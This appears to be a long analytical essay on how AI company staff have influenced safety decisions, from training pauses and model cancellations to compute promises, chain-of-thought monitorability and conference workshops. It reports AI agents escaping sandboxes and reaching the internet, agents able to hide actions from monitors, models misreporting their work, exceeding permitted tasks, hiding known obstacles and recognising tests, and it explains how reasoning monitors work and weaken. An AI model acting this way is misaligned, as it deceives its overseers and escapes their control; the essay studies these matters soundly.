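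Staff were asking for caution that summer, but their requests don't match the decision well in timing or content. The pacing letter came out eight days after OpenAI realised that its agents were probably to blame, and it did not ask for an immediate pause. Coxon did not resign until September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. Even so, the first stoppages directly followed the breach, which alone could explain them.

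Safety staff may still have influenced the details of the pause. They probably helped decide which work could resume and how much monitoring it needed, and OpenAI's leaders may have listened more closely because of earlier warnings. OpenAI has not published those discussions. There is good evidence that the breach led to the pause, but very little about who argued for it to last two weeks.

### Why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

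OpenAI was also testing Astra, a new model that was not involved in the attack. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

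Further tests removed most of the doubt about Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also worked out how to take control of a computer whose browser had opened a malicious file.

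OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to deal with the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also repeated the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

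OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get access within days, but that only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest cyber abilities at first.

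OpenAI credited the delay and the restrictions to test results and its Preparedness Framework, not to staff pressure. This is plausible because the framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. The employees who wrote those requirements may deserve some credit, but nobody has shown how much they had to argue for them. *Path to Astra* doesn't name the person who approved the launch, though the framework leaves that decision to Altman or a delegate.

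The launch was at best a partial success for employees who wanted a longer pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before releasing Astra, and said only that it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### Eleven days in September

The next pause came on about 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Staff are more likely to have influenced this one, because employees at several companies had been asking for a pause since Coxon resigned on 8 September.

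After twelve days of staff appeals had failed to bring about a pause, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI almost immediately stopped training to fix its defences. The appeals may have made executives more willing to stop so much work at once, though this isn't in any available account.

During the 11-day pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

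OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting safeguards on its released products, but that they had not verified this. An employee who had asked OpenAI to pause until its safeguards were adequate could reasonably think it had restarted too soon, though an executive could reply that the pause had given staff exactly what they wanted.

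### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed report, which Reuters and others relayed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relied on the New York Times. Both newspapers attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

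GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Journal that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The paper didn't identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

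Although the new model had got worse in other ways, it was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. A manager who wanted to launch could have cited that improvement, as managers had cited the A/B test in 2025, but this time the testers prevailed.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problems during testing, which makes this the clearest case of staff influence through a formal role. The reports quote Jain but don't describe an argument or name the person who made the final decision, so it is less clear whether anybody had to be persuaded. If executives had already agreed to cancel any model that did worse on those evaluations, the researchers only needed to report the results.

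One explanation for the different outcome is that OpenAI had learned from its mistake in 2025. Its new rules treated deception as one reason to block a launch. But no source connects those rules to this decision, and other things had changed. The testers had bad scores to point to in 2026, whereas in 2025 they had only an impression that went against good scores. An agent that can use software tools without supervision can also do more damage than a chatbot that flatters people.

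OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny. It had just disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, one of its models had accessed an Australian health database, and senators and state officials were investigating. Another incident involving a model OpenAI knew to be deceptive would have been very hard to defend. Cancelling the release also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company still had something to announce. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) notes that GPT-6.1 Sol, a less expensive model, launched at the conference on its own.

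Staff had been pressing for caution throughout that month, and Altman had told them that OpenAI could slow down, which might have made executives more comfortable with the cancellation. But the reports don't mention a petition, a threatened resignation or any other pressure from employees outside the testing process. Those employees had asked for a pause in development, not for OpenAI to cancel this model, and the decision followed the kind of test result that would justify it.

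### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new version. Like GPT-6 Astra, the replacement reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Riley reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards in ways that also restrict some legitimate security research.

OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it told users about its work, and the replacement did not clearly solve this problem. According to OpenAI's safety report on the new model, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", apparently the company's name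 for this behavior.

GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI cancelled. OpenAI hasn't published comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed most of the problem or accepted a lower standard. thezvi is pessimistic about the results OpenAI did publish, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests than in ordinary use could get the same score as its predecessor and be less safe.

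It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for speeding up AI research, the main worry of the staff who signed the pacing letter. They had not asked OpenAI to withhold such a model, so the release didn't break a promise to them, but their letter doesn't seem to have prevented the release.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release a new model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Safety staff can more easily win a delay of a few weeks than keep a company from releasing its best model for long.

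### Delays that stay secret

The public record probably understates how much influence staff have on release decisions. Staff who lose an argument about a launch have a reason to tell a reporter, as some did after Bard and GPT-4o, but those who persuade a manager to wait have little reason to and might lose the manager's trust by doing so.

Suppose staff raise 20 serious objections and win half of them. If six of the ten defeats leak but only one of the ten victories does, a reader will see seven cases and conclude that staff nearly always lose. Nobody knows the real proportions, but even a large gap between the numbers of known victories and defeats could result from what people choose to disclose.

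Some delays become public later. In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company told the public about the tool in March 2024 and said it was not yet ready to release it widely. There is no public account of safety staff arguing for the delay.

Companies can distort the record in the other direction. A business under investigation benefits from publicising its caution, and OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra in detail. The delays outsiders can study therefore tend to be ones the company wanted them to know about, and the company wrote the explanations.

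The table rates the evidence that staff changed each decision, rather than the evidence that they objected.

| Case | What staff wanted | Outcome | Other causes | Evidence of staff influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Gradual release | Full release after nine months | Leaders agreed; no product to delay | Moderate, through senior staff |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | No public record of a specific request | About six months of safety work | Testing improved the product | Weak |
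| Bard, 2023 | No launch yet | Launch as a limited experiment | Competition from ChatGPT; fear of more public errors | Strong that staff lost; weak for the limits |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More time for tests | Launch on schedule | Google's conference the next day | Strong that staff lost |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Attention to behaviour that felt wrong | Launch, withdrawal, then new rules | Complaints from users | Strong that testers lost on the launch; moderate for the rules |
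| First training pause, 2026 | General caution; government tools for pacing | Two-week pause, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face incident; Astra's test results | Weak |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | No public record of a specific request | Delay and limited access to cyber abilities | Existing safety framework; government attention | Weak, except through assigned testing |
| September pause, 2026 | Pause until safeguards were adequate | 11-day pause | A research model's access to the internet | Weak |
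| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers flagged deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled; replacement released in November | Recent incidents; investigations; another model ready | Moderate for testers; weak for outside pressure |

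## Whether staff advocacy has changed research priorities and safety resources

A company can delay a launch for a few weeks at modest cost, but research on controlling AI needs people and processors for years. OpenAI once promised its safety researchers a large share of its processors, but by most accounts they never got it.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the announcement's warning that such systems could lead to human extinction.

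It is hard to say how much persuasion this took. Sutskever had co-founded the company and sat on its board, so he could press for the resources without a petition. OpenAI also stood to gain, because it was recruiting researchers for the team and a guaranteed supply of processors would attract them.

In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, even though its total was nowhere near 20%. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Quartz's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually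 spent*.

Leike had resigned a few days before Kahn's article, within hours of Sutskever (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI disbanded the team the same week. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher who had left in February, gave TIME a similar account of the company's priorities after ChatGPT's release. Leike's statement is the best evidence that the team lacked computing power, because he put his name to it and knew what the team had asked for.

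Executives may have valued the research and still refused the team's requests, because ChatGPT's popularity had made processors scarce throughout the company. The team also lost its most powerful supporter when Sutskever lost much of his influence after voting to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Even so, if a co-founder and the head of alignment could not get the processors with a public promise behind them, a junior researcher writing a memo would be unlikely to succeed.

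### What the promise left out

OpenAI gave a percentage and a period of four years but did not explain how to calculate what the team was due at any particular time.

Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing for the following four years. The team's 20% share would be 200 units. If OpenAI had spread them evenly, the team would have received 50 a year, or about 42 by the time it closed in May 2024. But if OpenAI had planned to provide five units in the first year and most of the rest in the fourth, it would still have been on schedule when the team closed.

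The choice of total matters even more. The phrase "secured to date" limited the total to what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If OpenAI ended up using 10,000 units over the four years, the team's 200 would be 2%. Anyone who understood the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected 2,000. Readers therefore can't tell from The New Yorker's 1–2% how far OpenAI fell short unless they know which total the magazine used.

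OpenAI also did not define what would count towards the 20%. An hour on an old chip provides less computing power than an hour on a new one, and the company might have counted other teams' work, such as training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests. It did not promise to report the figures to its board, its staff or the public.

A promise that staff could enforce would specify the type of chip and the number of chip-hours due each quarter, list the projects that count toward the total, and require regular reports to a board committee. With such a promise, Leike could have shown the directors by the end of 2023 that a quarter's allocation had been missed. They might not have sided with him, but they couldn't have said that the chips weren't due yet.

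### The safety teams that followed

OpenAI moved Superalignment's remaining members into other research groups. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). In October the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. A Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, lasted until February 2026. If the Financial Times was right that the preparedness team has closed too, it was the fourth such group to close in a little over two years. OpenAI says that team still exists.

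Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI has kept publishing safety research, and a company might have good reason to put safety researchers into the teams that build its models. Rohin Shah thinks DeepMind has too few people doing that. But researchers spread across a company have no executive whose main job is to demand computing power for them. OpenAI has not published a running total of the people or computing power it devotes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether either has risen or fallen.

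The best-documented increase in safety resources followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its own staff's use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This takes roughly 20% more computing power, the same percentage OpenAI promised Superalignment, though of a different total. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

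An executive could justify a large budget with that result alone, whereas Superalignment's leaders had been asking for processors to prevent a problem that had not yet occurred. The incident probably explains the new spending better than staff pressure does, but OpenAI could respond quickly partly because its researchers already knew how to detect misbehaviour by reading models' written reasoning.

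### Why written reasoning helps oversight

Advanced AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, much as most people would work out 4,738 times 6,159 on paper. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well people can detect what a model is planning by reading its chain of thought.

Models need the text because nearly all of them are transformers, which pass information forward through a stack of layers and then produce a token, which is a word or part of one. A transformer can send the result of a later layer back to an earlier one only by writing something down and reading it again. If each layer can do one step of reasoning and a task requires 300 steps in sequence, a model with 100 layers has to write at least two notes before it answers.

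*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. Models cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. People can usually understand this reasoning because the models learned from human writing.

Training also affects how honest a model's written reasoning is. Developers typically reward a model for reaching the right answer and leave the reasoning alone, so the model gains nothing by hiding a bad intention there. If they punish reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write more presentable reasoning and misbehave anyway. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to protect it from this pressure. According to the essay, that protection is weakening because models increasingly mix their reasoning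 with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of those messages.

A looped transformer needs fewer notes because it can reuse its layers before it writes anything. In the example, two passes through the 100 layers would allow 200 steps between notes, so the model would need only one note. With three passes, it could answer without writing any. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, looping is commercially appealing because a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run.

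OpenAI introduced a modest amount of looping in GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki has said that the longest path through the computation for each token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His critics worry more about later models, because a company that benefits from a little looping will be tempted to use much more.

Readable notes don't guarantee safety even without looping. Korbak and colleagues warned that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and that a model could write down only the innocent part of a plan. They still thought monitoring the notes was useful enough to protect. The paper's 41 authors included Shah, Neel Nanda and Pachocki, and worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere.

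### From a joint paper to a proposed standard

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in their system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider them when training and releasing models. They said a company could still choose a less readable design but should explain why. They opposed an unconditional promise to preserve written reasoning as it was, because that might rule out better safety methods. They were speaking for themselves, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

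OpenAI soon did the first two things. It described a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025. The following April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In March 2026, OpenAI had also begun to report how well a model can deliberately shape its own reasoning. A low score suggests that the model would struggle to disguise a plan. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

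Staff influenced OpenAI's research on this subject mostly by doing it themselves. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper, joined the company, as did their co-author Jasmine Wang. They didn't have to persuade management, because Pachocki, the chief scientist, had signed the paper, and other OpenAI authors had already been studying the subject. The company would probably have built some tests without the paper, though perhaps later and with less attention from its rivals.

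Astra made the subject more contentious. Its system card reported a substantial fall in monitorability, and Korbak was assigned to find the cause. During the summer, employees of several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed in a draft that companies should not build such models, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with Pachocki and about two dozen others. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written their own version, asking companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

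Caution could be very expensive for a company that acted alone. Inc. Russia notes that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with little written reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which adds up over millions of requests. If every developer accepted the same rule, none would lose customers to a cheaper rival whose model's reasoning is harder to read.

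On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made its thinking harder to see. Pachocki called the reporting confused and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI's employees argued about it in public, and *Astra is hard to monitor* collects many of their posts. Wang called for a commitment by several companies. Micah Carroll, who works on the risks of AI that improves itself, thought everyone should want shared limits. Joshua Achiam disagreed. He thought written reasoning was too fragile to be a sound basis for safety, and that coordinating the industry around it would give false reassurance. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that something useful shouldn't be broken early just because it will break eventually, particularly when nobody has a replacement.

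Achiam's objection is a good reason to develop other methods, but a weak argument against a temporary standard. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had described written reasoning as one layer of protection among several. The standard could expire once developers showed that another kind of monitoring worked equally well.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang about a month later, for reasons they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they denied leaking the story and said it had undermined their work on the standard. They asked OpenAI not to pursue developments that further reduced monitorability while it relied on monitoring for safety. The company's research leaders replied that they agreed preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI".

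### What OpenAI has measured and what it has promised

On 10 November OpenAI released *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among the senior authors and Korbak credited for work he did before his dismissal. The study assessed monitorability indirectly, by measuring what models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

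The part about design is awkward for OpenAI because in September Pachocki attributed the decline to causes that did not depend on design changes, and Korbak agreed about Astra. The November results don't contradict them on how much looping affected Astra, but they support the case for limiting looping in future models. There is also reason to be cautious about the measures, since Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their notes were not always better at evading monitors.

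In December the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its own pre-release tests. The advocates' warning therefore no longer relies only on claims by them or OpenAI.

OpenAI's commitments are much less definite than its measurements. It says that it tests monitorability during training and before release. In Astra's system card, it also promised not to let monitoring deteriorate past a limit without new ways to show that its models were safe, but it did not say what the limit was. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as thezvi points out. OpenAI may reasonably believe that the model is still within the limit, since its monitors also watch what models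 do. Outsiders can't check this, just as they couldn't check the promise to Superalignment, because OpenAI never gave a figure they could hold it to.

OpenAI has not publicly ruled out more looping or agreed to the researchers' request to stop developments that reduce monitorability. Apollo's assessment, which began in November, will at least examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable.

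In his latest proposal for a common standard, on 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond certain limits until they can monitor them better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for its own models, where lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the mathematical model as if it were choosing among 2.1.

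Such a limit would address one of the causes OpenAI found in its November study, because models that predict text better can also do more without notes. But it would do little to stop companies from making models more capable in later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Rivals' scores are also difficult to compare because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test data, which shows support for sharing figures, a much smaller step than accepting a limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

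Staff at OpenAI, where the chief scientist is unusually sympathetic, have clearly influenced what the company studies and publishes about monitorability. They may also have influenced its vocabulary. The three researchers credit Wang with coining "pacing" in its present sense, and in November OpenAI described itself as pacing the development and release of its models. There is no sign yet that staff have made OpenAI give up a design it wanted to use.

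### Anthropic's pause pledge and its engineers

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by promising in its 2023 responsible scaling policy to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while others continued wouldn't help anyone.

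Kaplan attributed the change to competition, and neither staff pressure nor an incident seems to have caused it. Holden Karnofsky, a safety-minded employee who had argued that a pause by one company would achieve little, defended the new policy in public. His support shows that staff can favour looser commitments for reasons of safety. The change came in the same week that the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its limits on military use, but the timing is weak evidence that the government caused it, because that dispute had little to do with a pledge about training.

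In September, an employee who wanted Anthropic to stop training could no longer cite a rule that might require it, and had to persuade executives from scratch. Dario Amodei's essay that month did not replace the pledge. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, as thezvi quotes it, says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write such documents to prevent lawsuits, so the sentence may reveal little about what Amodei intends, but it gives staff no schedule to hold him to.

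Over the summer Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers, roughly 2.7% of its workforce by Andrew Trask's count, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Incidents are a more likely cause than staff advocacy, at least for the security work. At the end of July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Jacob Coxon did not resign until September, and the pacing letter had asked for government action rather than more security engineers. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to improve reliability and privacy, because customers would want both regardless of staff advocacy.

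Reassigning engineers is a more substantial change than publishing a statement, because they have to stop doing other work. Whether it slowed the development of more capable models depends on what they were working on before and how soon they went back to it.

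## Safety work at machine-learning conferences

A researcher can often take up a safety problem by planning a paper on it, whereas moving 150 engineers to new work takes an executive's decision. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the dominant machine-learning conferences, and researchers build careers on the papers they publish there. Companies value those papers because a good publication record helps them recruit. A manager who wouldn't give a researcher three months to think about deceptive models might approve three months for a paper on detecting them, particularly if a workshop has asked for such papers and set a deadline.

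Conferences also bring together people from rival companies without anyone having to arrange a meeting. A safety researcher from OpenAI can ask her counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for a problem, which raises far fewer antitrust questions than asking when they plan to launch. She also finds out how many of them share her worries, which matters if, as in Granovetter's model, each of them is waiting for others to speak first.

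Most safety work at conferences puts only indirect pressure on employers. A conference can't make a company delay a model, but its organisers can set conditions for publishing a paper. They can also make a neglected subject more respectable by giving it space on the programme and awarding a prize for work on it.

### From private meetings to regular workshops

The best-known early safety meetings were separate from the big conferences. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, invited academics and company researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research shortly afterwards, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The meeting had an unusually visible effect on research, though Musk was already worried about AI and might have funded the work anyway.

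The institute's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever both signed the principles. Nobody could enforce this one, and in 2024 OpenAI's staff complained that they had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests.

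Workshops inside the big conferences are easier to repeat. Researchers send in a proposal, and if the conference accepts it, they get a room for a day, choose the speakers and invite short papers. Reviewers are less demanding than at the main conference, and authors can usually submit the same work elsewhere later, so a company researcher risks little by trying out a safety project. ICML hosted a workshop on reliable machine learning in 2016, and ICLR hosted one on safety in 2019. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), NeurIPS held a workshop on the ethics and governance of AI in 2018 and similar ones each year afterwards. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine-learning safety offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that analysed how their work related to existential risk.

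By 2025 the workshops had become more specialised. ICML had one on technical AI governance. NeurIPS had one on safeguards against biological misuse and another, which Neel Nanda helped to organise, on what happens inside models.

Researchers can also write position papers, which argue for what the field should do and don't need a new experimental result. ICML opened a separate track for them in 2024, and NeurIPS in 2025. In one of ICML's first, researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability was also a position paper. An employee can list a peer-reviewed position paper among her year's achievements, while the same argument in a memo would be a complaint to her boss.

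### The meetings of 2025 and 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, runs invitation-only Alignment Workshops for people from industry, universities and government. *London Alignment Workshop* lists New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego among the earlier hosts, and one of the three big conferences was meeting in each city at about the same time. FAR.AI staff reported over 150 researchers in Singapore in 2025, over 300 in San Diego that December (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*), and more than 200 people in London in March 2026 (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*). The series moved to Seoul in July.

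FAR.AI also runs smaller workshops on single problems. About 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 to discuss how to detect and prevent deception by AI systems. In May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on secure and verifiable AI alongside a computer security conference, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. That subject is directly relevant to the pacing letter's request.

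The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, as ICT4Peace, a participating organisation, reported. Attendance was free, but people had to apply with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference, in February 2026, lasted three days and drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries (Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*). A search of the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference returns 58 items, including one on privacy in language models and one on which tasks people would like robots to take over. The association evidently attracts many people whose main concern isn't catastrophe.

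In May 2026, the organisers of the Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford offered a free day with room for 300 people, including speakers and staff, and unlimited places online (TAIS).

### The impact-statement experiment

In 2020 the four programme chairs of NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Two of the chairs worked at companies, Raia Hadsell at DeepMind and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato at Facebook. Through the conference, they could set a requirement for their colleagues and competitors that neither could easily have imposed at work.

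The section didn't count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section didn't apply to them, and the conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, including Jan Leike, set out the possible effects of such a rule. Researchers might notice a danger early enough to work on a remedy or change direction, and policymakers might learn what worried them. But researchers might also write superficial statements, or come to resent ethics as paperwork. The group described a British funding scheme that had asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects. Most applicants wrote about minor dangers such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society.

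For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers. They treated any statement longer than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones individually. About 10% of papers had opted out, usually by saying the section did not apply, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences.

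The same group counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to test whether authors dwelt on benefits. The positive words appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and the negative words 3.6 times. The group called this a crude measure. It misses benefits described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals, so the real tilt towards benefits could be larger.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read fewer statements more closely. They took papers in random order, sorted passages into themes, and stopped after 300 statements because further ones added little. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%. Humans losing control of AI was not among the themes they reported. Some authors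 denied that their work could do any harm. Others listed benefits and ended with a short caveat, such as one team's remark that any reinforcement learning method might be put to military use. Nanayakkara did the initial sorting and discussed it with the other two, so another team might have drawn the categories differently.

Many authors seem to have written their statements quickly. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and over 75% believed it had no effect on the decision about their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think. The survey went out through mailing lists, Slack and social media, which probably attracted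 people with strong opinions about the rule.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of that year's best paper awards. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the co-authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Dario Amodei was the paper's senior author. OpenAI was already offering commercial access to the model, so people can evidently think hard about the consequences of their research and still go ahead with it. GPT-3 did as much as any system to start the race towards larger language models.

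### What happened when the statement became optional

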